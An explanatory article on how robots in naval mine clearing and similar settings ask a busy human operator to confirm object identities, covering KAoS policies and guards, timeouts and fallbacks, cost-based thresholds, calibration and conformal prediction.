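# Robots that must ask a busy operator to identify an object: requests, timeouts and fallbacks

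## A robot that cannot identify an object and an operator who is busy

Some robots must ask a person when they cannot identify an object. The person usually has other work to do, so they may miss the question, answer late or answer incorrectly. Somebody has to decide in advance what the robot does in each case.

In an early case from naval mine clearing, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola, Florida, ran a project for the US Office of Naval Research in the mid-2000s in which robots looked for a clear lane of approach ahead of an amphibious landing. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2006) describes a demonstration in which one person managed four remote Pioneer 3-AT robots, small wheeled research machines, through a dialogue system. The robots divided the search among themselves and kept one another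 up to date. When a robot found an object that it could not classify well enough, a rule required it to get help. Bradshaw, Jung and Kulkarni (2005) wrote that the Navy-sponsored research aimed to improve de-mining through more effective interaction between people and robots.

The operator in this scenario had other work besides identifying objects. If the radio network failed, the robots could leave their search to restore it, but only with the operator's approval. Any of the four robots could come upon something odd at any moment, and two could do so at once. In a real landing, the operator might also be talking to headquarters. A robot could therefore find something that may be a mine, ask for help as ordered, and get no answer. IHMC used a program called Kaa to handle part of this problem by adjusting how much the robots decided for themselves. The problem extends well beyond mine clearing.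 Robotaxis face it on public roads when they cannot interpret a scene and call on remote staff.

The *operator* is the person who receives the robot's requests, whether on site or far away. The *primary task* is the work the operator is doing when a request arrives, and *workload* is the total demand that the operator's current tasks place on their time and attention. A *confirmation request* is a question the robot asks the operator about what an object is, when the robot's next action depends on the answer. A robot that files a photograph for someone to look at next week and drives on has not made a confirmation request, because its next action does not depend on the answer.

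Roboticists often use *policy* for a complete mapping from states to actions, as Johnson and colleagues point out. A learned mapping from sensor data to actions is better called a *controller*, so that "policy" can mean an explicit, enforceable rule about what a robot may or must do. An *authorization* is a policy that permits or forbids an action, and an *obligation* is a policy that requires an action or waives the requirement. The IHMC rule about getting help was an obligation, while a ban on driving past an unidentified object would be an authorization. The *guard* is the software that checks a robot's intended action against its policies before the action runs. In KAoS, the system that held IHMC's policies, each robot had its own guard.

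### How a robot labels an object

A robot identifies an object from sensor data. Many robots use camera images, but mine-hunting robots usually use sonar, which shows an object on the seabed as a bright echo with an acoustic shadow. A program trained on examples then scores each candidate label on a fixed list.

In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) built such a program, which labels small square patches of a sonar image as background, mine-like contact, or non-mine bottom object (something on the seabed that is not a mine). Suppose a program like this gives a patch invented scores of 0.3 for mine-like, 0.6 for non-mine object and 0.1 for background. If it returns only the label with the highest score, it reports a harmless object and omits the 0.3 score for mine-like. A robot that must ask for help therefore needs the scores as well as the top label.

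Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, trained neural networks to separate targets from everything else in sonar images. Training adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time so that its output comes closer to the true labels of the training images. Because there are only two labels, anything that then scores above a chosen threshold, usually 0.5, counts as a target.

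*Calibration* is the agreement between a program's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated program labels a hundred objects as mines with a confidence of 0.9, about ninety of them are mines. Training does not guarantee this agreement. Moore and colleagues trained their networks to give less weight to easy examples, and they say that classifiers trained this way are poorly calibrated. They therefore reported results at whichever threshold gave the best score, instead of at 0.5. This is a reasonable way to compare networks in a laboratory, but a robot at sea needs its threshold before anyone knows the right answers.

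The best three-label program that Kwon and colleagues tested labelled 83.8% of patches correctly. It did worst on harmless bottom objects, where its F1 score (a measure that combines how many of the objects a program finds with how many of its finds are correct) was 0.734, against an average of 0.820 over the three labels. In a simpler test, mine-like against everything else, two versions of the program found about 91% of the mine-like contacts and labelled the rest harmless. The data came from a public collection of 1,170 sonar images, of which only 304 contain any labelled object. The test sets held only 110 and 86 patches, so a handful of different patches could change the percentages noticeably.

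A mine-like object is also not necessarily a mine. Naval mine clearing typically runs through detection, classification, identification and disposal, and side-scan sonar, the type Kwon and colleagues used, serves mainly in the first two stages. Even with a perfect classifier of sonar patches, a robot in the lane would still have to determine whether a mine-like object is a mine or pass the question to the operator.

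A robot may be unsure what an object is because the object is half buried or far away, or because the water is murky. A second look from a different angle may then be enough to identify it without asking the operator. The robot may also be unsure because different objects resemble each other, which is harder to resolve. An oil drum and a cylindrical mine can return much the same echo, and a second echo of the same kind may add little information.

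A robot may also meet a kind of object its program never learned. The three labels in *Mine-JEPA* include no "none of these", so an unfamiliar object still gets one of the three, possibly with a high score. Neural networks can also learn accidental patterns in their training images and make mistakes on new ones. To look for this failure, Moore and colleagues used sonar data from three geographic locations, each time testing the networks on a location left out of training. Tech Briefs' *Army Enables Robots to Learn New Concepts* describes a computational model from US Army researchers that lets a robot ask soldiers clarifying questions about a new object or location and learn from the replies. This only helps if the robot can detect that the object is new.

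### Doubt about the object, doubt about the instruction

Robots also ask people questions for a different reason, because they cannot work out what the person wants. Researchers have often failed to distinguish the two reasons. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that the field uses its terms inconsistently, and they propose separate definitions for the three in the title, with household examples. Uncertainty is a lack of information, as when a user tells a robot to pick up a toy car from under the table and the robot cannot see whether a car is there. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if there are several apples. An order to clean a table thoroughly is vague, because "thoroughly" has no exact boundary.

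Like the robot in the toy-car example, the mine-clearing robot has a clear instruction but lacks a fact about its surroundings, in this case whether an object on the seabed is a mine. The operator can be wrong about that, whereas only the user can say which apple they meant, and their answer is more or less correct by definition. A person also isn't always the best source for a fact about the surroundings. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues would have the robot move to where it can see more.

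A robot can know what an object is and still be uncertain what to do about it. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates uncertainty in perception from uncertainty in decision-making, and notes that the latter can persist even when a robot's visual perception is perfect. For example, a robot may be certain that an object is a mine but not know whether to mark it, go round it or stop. A confirmation request covers only the object's identity, so that choice is left to the policies or to a further question.

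### From the sighting to the fallback

From the moment a robot senses an object, the steps run as follows:

1. The robot computes a confidence for each candidate label.
2. The guard checks the robot's intended action against the policies, which determine whether the robot must ask.
3. The robot sends a confirmation request.
4. The operator notices the request, turns from the primary task and answers.
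5. The robot acts on the answer or, if none has come in time, on a plan laid down beforehand.

The *timeout* is how long the system waits for an answer before taking its next step. The *fallback* is what it does if no answer arrives in that time. In a *safe hold*, the robot stops or keeps its distance and leaves the object unidentified. With a *conservative label*, it treats the object as the most dangerous of the possibilities. A fallback can also be a *delegated decision*, in which a policy lets the robot or another program, under stated conditions, make a choice normally reserved for a person.

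Four bad outcomes can follow, and they call for different repairs.

The robot does not ask for help if its program confidently gives a mine a harmless label. No policy applies, so the robot drives on, and nobody receives any sign that it should have asked. *INSIGHT* (2025) addresses a related problem for vision-language-action models, which are controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method uses the uncertainty in the probabilities behind each part of a movement command to predict, at each step, whether the robot should ask for help instead of carrying out the command. A prediction counts as correct when it matches a real failure, either a lack of progress at that step or a task that ends badly. This test is sensible because it ties the need for help to what happens rather than to how uncertain the controller is. But a method that relies on the controller's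 own probabilities will probably struggle when the controller is confidently wrong.

A *missed request* is a confirmation request that gets no answer before its timeout. The operator may never have seen it, may have seen it and forgotten it, or may not have reached it yet in a queue of requests. These cases can look identical to the robot, which detects only that no answer came. The difference matters to the designer because a louder alert might help with an unseen request but do nothing to shorten a queue.

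**The operator's answer may be wrong.** The operator gets the same murky image that the classifier could not identify, looks at it for two seconds between other jobs, and says "rock". With four robots in the lane, the operator may also confuse one robot's object with another's. *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction* argues that a robot should adapt to its operators, for instance by choosing questions based on how well each operator can answer them. A wrong answer can do more damage than no answer, because any reply cancels the timeout and the robot acts on it instead of starting the fallback.

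Any fallback the robot uses when the operator doesn't answer can do harm. If the robot stops in the only usable lane, it blocks that lane. If it labels the object hazardous as a precaution, it can close a lane that contained only scrap metal. If the policy lets the robot decide for itself, it may pass a mine that a person would have caught.

Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. A robot that asks about every doubtful object will pass fewer mines without reporting them, but it adds to the operator's workload, and an overloaded operator misses more requests and has less time to answer each one. A longer timeout gives the operator a better chance to reply but keeps the robot idle for longer.

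### An invented case with fixed numbers

Choosing between these bad options requires numbers. The following case and all its figures are invented. A robot searching a lane before a landing finds an object on the seabed while its operator is busy with something else.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the object is a mine | 0.3 |
| Cost of passing a mine as harmless | 1,000 |
| Cost of marking a harmless object as a mine | 10 |
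| Cost of asking, in operator time | 2 |
| Cost of waiting, per minute | 0.5 |

The 0.3 is calibrated, meaning that out of many objects that looked like this one to the robot, three in ten would be mines. The costs are in arbitrary units that put a damaged landing craft, a needless detour and a minute of someone's attention on one scale. Only their proportions matter, so multiplying every cost by ten would not change any of the robot's choices.

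Marking a harmless object carries a penalty because the landing force must then avoid it or send someone to deal with it. Asking the operator hurts performance on the primary task while they look at the picture, and waiting delays the search. Marking a real mine and passing a harmless object carry no penalty because both are correct.

Fixed values for delay and interruption let a reader check the sums by hand, but they leave out how the harm varies in practice. A ten-minute delay might do no harm, but one more minute might make the whole operation fail because the tide has turned. An interruption does more harm when the operator is handling an emergency than when the radio is quiet.

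Each site has to set its own figures, and the 1,000 deserves the most debate. It is the number of needless markings the people in charge would accept to avoid one missed mine, a judgement about lives and equipment that no sensor can make. It would be far too high for a training range with dummy mines. A landing force waiting offshore under fire would want to give each minute of delay a much higher weight than 0.5.

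## Writing the rule that makes the robot ask

The robot in the invented case has found an object with a 0.3 chance of being a mine, and it needs a rule that makes it ask the operator before it drives on. An engineer could write that rule into the robot's own program, where most roboticists put such limits when Johnson and colleagues were writing. IHMC instead put it in KAoS, as a separate policy that an operator can read and change.

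### The parts of a policy

A KAoS policy has an actor, an action and a constraint. The actor can be a single robot, a class of robots or a person. The constraint is one of four types, shown here with invented examples from a mine lane.

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | A robot may back away from any object |
| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | A robot may not drive past an unidentified object |
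| Positive obligation | Requires an action | A robot must get help with an object it cannot classify |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | A robot need not ask about objects in an area that divers have searched |

*New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) gives the general form of a policy as an English sentence with blanks for the actor, the constraint, the action and the action's attributes. The user fills the blanks from menus. Attributes narrow a policy, for example by letting a robot request assistance only from current members of its team. An obligation also needs a trigger, the event or condition that brings it into effect. In one of the paper's examples, an operator must end a radio transmission once two hours have passed.

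The menus draw on an *ontology*, a shared vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they relate. If the ontology lists the Pioneer as a kind of robot, a policy about robots covers every Pioneer, including any that join the team later. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot warning people before it moves. A programmer could easily make Robot X beep first, but the KAoS policy requires all robots to give a warning, and each complies in its own way, by beeping or flashing its lights. A rule about getting classification help can likewise cover a robot that sends the operator a photograph and another that sends a sonar image.

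The ontology also links large tasks to their parts. In a demonstration for NASA, a policy barred a robot from moving because it already had another job. An astronaut then told it to take his picture. The task failed because the robot was too far away to do it without moving, although no policy mentioned pictures. The failure obliged the robot to tell the astronaut and, if he agreed, to try to pass the job to a second robot. Similarly, a ban on passing one object in a mine lane can stop the larger task of searching the rest of the lane.

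Policies can conflict: one might require a robot to radio for help while another forbids it to use the radio. KAoS checks for conflicts whenever someone adds a policy, and uses a ranking to decide which policy takes precedence. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes a version that ranked policies by a priority number and the time of their last update, favoring higher numbers and newer policies. If the ranking didn't resolve a conflict, the administrator could delete a policy, change its priority or have KAoS narrow it to remove the overlap.

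Software can compare priority numbers quickly, but Uszok and colleagues found that people may struggle to choose meaningful ones. So they were adding other ways to rank policies, such as by who issued them, by how specific they are, or by putting bans ahead of permissions. If newer policies take precedence, a hurried order in the middle of a landing could unintentionally override the safety rule about mines.

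Policies can cause problems together even when they don't conflict. Jung and colleagues describe one policy that stops the members of a group from communicating with each other and another that stops them from communicating with outsiders. Together, these policies leave the members unable to communicate with anyone. Something similar could happen in a mine lane if one policy forbids questions to anyone outside the team and another forbids questions to anyone without mine training. A robot whose team has no trained member would then have nobody to ask. Jung and colleagues hoped that KAoS would eventually flag such cases, which implies that a person had to spot them in the version they describe.

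### One action through the guard

Each robot's guard keeps a copy of the policies that concern that robot. KAoS does the slow reasoning when someone adds or changes a policy, then gives the guard a compact lookup table. The guard can also reload saved policies without contacting the central directory, so a robot that loses its radio link still has its rules, though it can no longer reach the person it must ask.

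Suppose an object counts as cleared only if its chance of being a mine is below a set limit or the operator has identified it as harmless. In the invented case, the robot's planned route continues down the lane, past an object that is not cleared.

1. The robot's software describes the intended action in the shared vocabulary: this robot, a movement, a route past an object that is not cleared.
2. The guard goes through its policies in order of priority and picks out those that match the description.
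3. A ban on passing objects that are not cleared matches. The guard refuses the movement and returns an error that identifies the ban.
4. The guard also returns any obligations that apply, with the most important first. The object's 0.3 lies in the range that requires a question, so the robot must get help with classification.
5. The robot sends a confirmation request. Sending it is also an action, and the guard can check whether this robot may put questions to this person.
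6. The operator answers that the object is harmless, and its status changes to cleared. The robot proposes the same movement again, and this time the guard allows it.

If the operator answers that the object is a mine, it stays uncleared and the ban still applies. The robot then has to propose a different route.

Johnson and colleagues put the delay at about ten milliseconds for an action that needs a policy check, with no significant delay for actions that no policy concerns. At the invented penalty of 0.5 per minute of waiting, ten milliseconds adds less than 0.0001. Nearly all the delay in this sequence comes from the person in step 6. Ten milliseconds could matter to a robot keeping its balance, and Johnson and colleagues advise against using policies for that kind of low-level control.

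The ban in step 3 and the obligation in step 4 are separate policies. The designer needs both, because the obligation alone does not stop a robot from asking its question and driving on before the answer comes. For the naval demonstration, Johnson and colleagues mention only the obligation.

The two policies also differ in how well they work when the robot's software is faulty. The guard screens commands on their way to the robot, so it can refuse a movement even if the program that proposed it is faulty. But it cannot make a faulty program ask a question, because it only returns the obligation, which the program must then interpret and carry out. Uszok and colleagues describe an optional monitor that notifies the responsible people when it detects an unmet obligation. If the asking routine is broken, a robot with both policies stops in front of the object and stays there, while a robot with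 only the obligation drives past it.

### What a rule outside the robot can and cannot do

The clearest benefit of keeping a rule outside the robot's code is that people other than the programmer can inspect it. In *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008) complain that critical limits are often buried in a robot's code, where only its developer can understand them. A commander who is accountable for a missed mine can read a separate policy before the mission and object to it.

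People can also change a policy while the robots are working. During the naval demonstration, a new policy closed the landing craft's staging area to the returning robots, which went around it without any change to their code. Johnson and colleagues also used policies to limit how far the robots could classify objects by themselves, based on how competent the operator judged them. The operator could relax that limit as confidence grew, or tighten it for one robot that was doing badly.

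A rule outside the robot's program can catch errors that the program cannot detect. Johnson and colleagues cite an accident in which an uncrewed aircraft received an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots and executed it. Its operators knew the speed limit for taxiing, but the aircraft did not have that information. A guard with a speed policy could have blocked the command.

The evidence for these benefits consists of demonstrations. Johnson and colleagues planned to develop measures of the benefit as their next step. The 2008 paper reports a larger exercise, in which two people and five robots hunted for an intruder on a Navy pier, but it does not compare them with robots that had the same rules in their code. The demonstrations show that policies can govern real robots, but not whether operators catch more errors or work faster as a result.

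**The guard does not check whether the classifier's score is right.** If the classifier confidently labels a mine harmless, the mine counts as cleared and the rule never fires. Uszok and colleagues list uncertainty in the information used for policy checks as a topic for future research.

A gap in the vocabulary can have the same result. The KAoS ontology needs to include only the actions that policies might restrict, but someone has to foresee which those are. If the team fits a robot with an arm and nobody adds "lift an object" to the vocabulary, the ban on driving past an uncleared object does not stop the robot from picking the object up.

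KAoS has a partial remedy, a default for actions that no policy covers. Uszok and colleagues call a group of actors "tyrannical" if its default forbids everything that no policy explicitly permits, and "laissez-faire" if it allows everything that no policy forbids. A tyrannical default would be safer near mines, but it would also block many harmless actions that nobody thought to list. It still would not stop an action that the robot's software never submits to the guard.

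### Seven fields for a rule about asking

A usable rule must specify more than when the robot asks. The table lists seven things to write down, fills them in for the invented case, and compares the result with the bare rule "ask if unsure".

| Field | Rule for the mine lane | "Ask if unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chance that the object is a mine lies between two limits set before the mission, or the classifier returns no score | No measurable meaning of "unsure" |
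| Actions blocked | Driving past the object, recording it as harmless, reporting the lane clear | None |
| Who may answer | The operator on duty for the lane, or a deputy listed in the mission plan | Anyone, possibly another robot |
| What the robot does meanwhile | Keeps a set distance, looks again from another angle, searches areas it can reach without passing the object | Anything, including driving on |
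| Timeout | A fixed number of minutes after the robot sends the request | None |
| Fallback | Mark the object as a mine and plan a route round it | None |
| Limits nobody may override at run time | No one may switch the rule off, raise the lower limit or treat silence as "harmless" | None |

The two limits in the trigger depend on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Below the lower limit, the robot may treat the object as harmless. Above the upper limit, it marks the object as a mine without asking. Between them it asks, as it does with the score of 0.3 in the invented case. A missing score also triggers the rule, because a crashed classifier cannot signal uncertainty. If a second look moves the score outside the limits, the robot can withdraw its question and act on the new score, which saves the operator some work.

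Two competent programmers could implement "ask if unsure" in incompatible ways. One might have the robot ask only when its top label scores below 0.5, so it would not ask about the sonar patch that scored 0.6 for a harmless object and 0.3 for a mine. The other might have it ask whenever a second label scores above 0.05, and the operator would get many questions about rocks. Both programs follow the instruction, so a reviewer would have to read the code to find the difference.

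"Who may answer" should refer to a role rather than a named person, so that the rule still works after a change of shift. In the pier exercise, KAoS looked up the current holder of a role when a policy needed that person. The designer can also define the role to exclude people and programs whose answers should not count, such as a second robot running the same classifier on the same image.

In KAoS, the completed table would become several policies. The trigger goes into an obligation to ask, and the blocked actions become a set of bans. Attributes restrict whom the robot may ask. The timeout and fallback form a second obligation, which takes effect if no answer arrives within the set time. The last row needs policies about policies, to stop people and programs, including Kaa, from changing the other policies during the mission. KAoS can express these because its ontology includes operations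 on KAoS itself among the actions a policy can govern.

### Learned asking

Many recent robots have no explicit rule about asking. Some designers describe the task to a large language model and let it decide when to ask. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, point out that this approach either needs careful prompting to keep the robot from asking too much or assumes that the robot has a complete and error-free description of its surroundings. A robot facing a half-buried object does not have such a description.

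Ramrakhya and colleagues instead trained a model to decide when to ask. Their simulated robot had to fetch a particular object in a home after an incomplete instruction, such as "bring the cup" when there were several cups. At each step, a model that processes both images and text chose one of 116 ready-made skills or asked a question. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. A separate language model with full information about the simulated home worked out useful steps and good sequences of questions for each task, and the scores were based on these. The trained model beat every alternative, including GPT-4o without special training, by 40.3% in success rate in new scenes and by 19.1% on new tasks that needed more questions than those in training.

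When the researchers rewarded only progress on the task, not good questions, the trained model performed little better than chance. It did not learn to ask useful questions from the goal of fetching the right cup, so someone still had to define a good question. That definition went into the training scores, where an operator would find it much harder to inspect than a policy.

These results apply only partly to mine clearing. The robot was uncertain about its instruction, whereas the mine-clearing robot is uncertain about the object. A language model answered the robot's questions, with complete information about the scene and no other work to do. Success also rose as the researchers allowed the robot more questions, but each question takes a busy operator's attention away from other work.

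*Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) shows the burden on the person more clearly. It describes a small controller trained to decide when a robot should carry on and when it should call for human help. The best version raised success by 20 percent, on a measure that gives less credit for roundabout routes, with a human interaction ratio of 21 percent. That ratio may suit one robot with one attentive helper, but if it corresponds to a share of working time, four robots would take up 84 percent of one operator's time even if their calls never overlapped.

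A trained model may well time its questions better than an explicit rule, because it can combine many signs of trouble that no one would think to write into a trigger, such as a strange outline, a failed attempt or an odd sequence of images. But an explicit rule keeps the robot from moving whenever its trigger is met and the guard is working, and an investigator can later check whether the block held. A success rate averaged over simulated homes doesn't give that assurance for a particular object in a particular lane.

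A designer can combine a fixed rule with a trained model, provided the model can only add questions to those the rule requires. Ramrakhya and colleagues' system already combines the two in a modest way, because a filter outside the trained model restricts its output to valid actions. A guard at the same point could block the skill "drive past the object" until the object is cleared, however confident the model is. Neither the rule nor the model helps when the classifier and the model make the same mistake about the same image, which is more likely if they learned from the same data.

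## Deciding when an identification is too uncertain

Under the mine-lane rule, the robot asks when the chance of a mine lies between two limits, and the costs in the invented case determine where those limits should be. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the general method for pattern-recognition programs that may decline to classify a doubtful input. Such a program should decline when its best guess has a higher expected cost than declining. For a robot with an operator, declining means sending a confirmation request.

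### The limits that follow from the costs

Suppose the object is a mine with probability p. If the robot records it as harmless, the penalty for being wrong is 1,000, so the expected penalty is 1000p. If the robot marks it as a mine, the penalty for being wrong is 10, so the expected penalty is 10(1 − p). We assume for now that the operator answers at once and is always right, so asking has a penalty of 2, whatever the object is.

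The robot should ask when 2 is less than both other costs, which means 1000p > 2 and 10(1 − p) > 2. Both hold when 0.002 < p < 0.8.

| Chance of a mine | Cost of calling it harmless | Cost of marking it | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Call it harmless |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 300 | 7 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 2 | Mark it |

At the running example's 0.3, marking is the cheaper of the two unaided decisions, and asking saves 5 compared with it.

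The band is lopsided because the penalties for the two mistakes are so different. If both were 10, the robot would ask when the probability of a mine was between 0.2 and 0.8, which is the same as asking whenever its top label had a probability below 0.8. Raising the penalty for a missed mine to 1,000 reduces the lower limit to 0.002 and leaves the upper limit at 0.8.

Asking the operator saves the most when the chance that an object is a mine is about 0.0099, or 1%. At that chance, the two unaided costs are equal, and a robot with no operator would switch from "harmless" to "mine". Asking saves 7.9 there, but only 3 at a chance of 0.5. Many people would consider an object with a 1% chance of being a mine fairly certain to be harmless.

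An answer is worth at most 9.9 here, because the robot can always mark the object instead. Waiting reduces that value. If the answer takes four minutes, the total penalty for asking is 4, and the band narrows to between 0.004 and 0.6. The band also narrows if the operator sometimes answers wrongly or if a heavy workload raises the penalty for each interruption.

Engineers applied the same reasoning in factories well before the current language models. *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-armed Baxter robot that picked parts out of a jumbled bin. It computed a confidence for the part's identity and how the part lay, then either went ahead or called a remote person to resolve the doubt. The University of Maryland's *Building a smarter industrial robot* describes the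 same group's RoboSAM, a robot that can photograph a buried part and send the pictures to a "human on call". Satyandra Gupta, one of the researchers, argues that helping a robot usually costs much less than recovering from a system shutdown.

A bad pick in a factory soon becomes obvious, so engineers can adjust the threshold from experience. When a robot passes a mine without identifying it, nothing reveals the error, so engineers have to set its thresholds correctly before the mission.

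### Whether a score of 0.3 means three in ten

The limits work only if the robot's scores match real frequencies. Suppose a classifier gives a mine score of 0.001 to objects of which 2% are mines. The robot drives past each one, with an expected loss of 20, when the loss from asking is only 2. An error at high scores does less damage. If objects that score 0.9 are mines only 60% of the time, the robot marks each one with an expected loss of 4, compared with 2 for asking.

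To measure calibration, a tester sorts labelled objects into bins by the program's confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of objects the program identified correctly. A *reliability diagram* plots one against the other. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between them, with more weight given to bins that hold more objects. Suppose there are two bins of 100 objects each. In the first, the average confidence is 0.95 and the program identifies 80 objects correctly, so the gap is 0.15. In the second, the average confidence is 0.65 and the program identifies 60 correctly, so the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error is then 0.10. Testers also use the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the identification was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

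A low expected calibration error would not be enough for the mine lane. With ten bins of equal width, scores of 0.001 and 0.09 for "mine" fall into the same bin, although the robot passes the first object and asks about the second. Checking the lower limit takes a lot of data. A common rule of thumb is that if a tester finds no mines among n objects, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The tester would therefore need 1,500 objects that the robot passes, with no mines among them, to show that fewer than 0.2% of such objects are mines. The public sonar collection that Kwon and colleagues used is far too small for that.

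A neural network can become more confident without becoming more accurate, because training keeps rewarding a higher score for the right label even after that label ranks first. The raw scores still look like probabilities because the network's last step makes them add up to one.

Many vision-language models, which process images and text together, give users no internal scores, so developers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, tested this on visual grounding, which means finding the object in an image that a phrase refers to. Using the stated numbers to choose which objects to ask a person about worked little better than choosing at random, partly because the model gave similar numbers to several objects in the same image. The researchers argue that a model's confidence comes from the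 same parameters as its answer and therefore has the same biases. Two of the three set-ups were mostly overconfident, and the third was generally underconfident.

After training, a team can correct the scores using labelled examples that it held out. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, and *isotonic regression* fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Isotonic regression gave the most consistent results in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. But all three methods give objects with the same original score the same corrected score, so they can't separate a mine from a rock if both score 0.05.

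Zhang and colleagues therefore built a separate estimator outside the model. For each candidate object, it looks up labelled examples with similar wording and a similar appearance, and counts how often the model was right about them. They tested it with Molmo, a vision-language model that points at objects, on images of cluttered indoor scenes collected for robot grasping. On one test set, accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 69.1%. A measure of how well the scores rank right candidates above wrong ones rose from 44.4 to 66.6 out of 100. The second comparison favours the estimator, because Molmo alone gave only yes-or-no answers, which leave little to rank. On ordinary photographs, the researchers also gave the model the same request with several altered copies of the input and checked whether its answers agreed. This did about as well as the estimator, sometimes better, and combining the two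 methods did best.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* turns a program's scores into a set of labels that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. For example, if a sonar classifier has three possible labels and the error allowance is 10%, the set should contain the right label in about 90% of cases.

1. The team collects 19 sonar patches whose true labels it knows and that the classifier did not see in training.
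2. For each patch, it subtracts the classifier's score for the true label from 1. The result, called a nonconformity score, is small when the classifier favoured the right label.
3. It sorts the 19 results and takes the 18th smallest. Suppose that value is 0.75.
4. For a new patch, the robot makes the same subtraction for every label on the list and keeps each label whose result is 0.75 or less. In this case that means every label with a classifier score of at least 0.25.
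5. If one label remains, the robot acts on it. If more than one remains, it asks.

The invented patch from the beginning scored 0.6 for a harmless object, 0.3 for mine-like and 0.1 for background. The harmless and mine-like labels pass and background does not, so the robot asks the operator.

Using the 18th value keeps the true label in the set with a probability of at least 18 in 20, if the new patch comes from the same source as the 19 calibration patches. The nonconformity score of its true label is then equally likely to take any of 20 places in the joint ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than the 18th calibration value.

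*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) gives the general form of the cut-off. With n examples and an error allowance α, it is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The chance that the set contains the true label is then at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as long as no two scores are tied. This holds however poor the classifier is, but with random scores the sets would be so large that the robot would ask nearly every time.

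The fifth step misses one case. With a stricter cut-off, every label can fail, leaving the set empty. A program that asks only if more than one label remains would then send no request about the object. Asking unless exactly one label remains fixes this.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over new objects that resemble the calibration examples, so it can hold even if the robot fails on the objects that matter most. If five objects in a hundred are mines, the sets could leave out "mine" for all five and still contain the right label for the other 95.

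A team can fix this by calibrating on mines alone, so that the guarantee applies to mines rather than to all objects together. The team then needs many more labelled mines, with at least 99 to limit misses to one mine in 100 and at least 499 to limit them to one in 500. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted list, and the only valid choice is to keep "mine" in every set, so the robot never clears an object by itself.

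The guarantee also does not apply separately to the decisions the robot makes alone. Suppose the robot labels 100 objects. For 50 of them it gives a set of several labels that includes the right one, and the operator chooses from the set. For the other 50 it gives a single label, and ten of those labels are wrong. The sets contain the right label 90% of the time, as promised, but the robot's unaided decisions are right only 80% of the time. A commander who assumed those decisions were 90% reliable would expect half as many errors as the robot actually makes.

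A search also involves more than one object. If each set has a 90% chance of containing the right label and the errors are independent, the chance that ten sets all contain the right label is only 35%. Calibrating on whole searches instead of single objects solves this. The team takes the worst nonconformity score from each past search and uses those scores to set the cut-off, which leads to larger sets and more questions.

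Moving to a new site breaks the assumption that new objects resemble the old ones. The seabed may be rockier, or the sonar may produce a different kind of echo. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues gave their estimator labelled examples from the wrong kind of image. On ordinary photographs, Molmo scored 69.3 on the ranking measure with examples from the grasping scenes, compared with 69.5 without the estimator and 80.9 with matching examples. The mismatch therefore removed the estimator's benefit but did almost no harm. A conformal cut-off from the wrong site could be worse, because the robot would still treat its sets as 90% reliable without grounds for doing so.

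A cut-off that works for a few candidates can fail for many. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Uncertainty Alignment for Robotic Scene Understanding* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) gives the example of a robot that matches a spoken description to the rooms of a building. Two matching rooms might score 0.4 each in a small building but only about 0.095 each in one with ten rooms. A cut-off of 0.25 would keep both rooms in the first building and neither in the second. Likewise, a team that adds labels to a sonar classifier should recalibrate it.

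### KnowNo and the systems that followed

*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) popularized conformal prediction for robots that plan with a large language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the language model propose several next actions as a multiple-choice question, then applies the steps above to the model's internal scores for the option letters. The robot acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do. For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the whole sequence. Its questions are mostly about what the person wants, so the mine-clearing robot can use the method but can't assume the same success rates.

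In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) repeated one of KnowNo's experiments on 300 tasks with a newer language model, GPT-3.5. The robot asked for help in 80% of the tasks and succeeded in 79%. They found these results consistent with the original ones.

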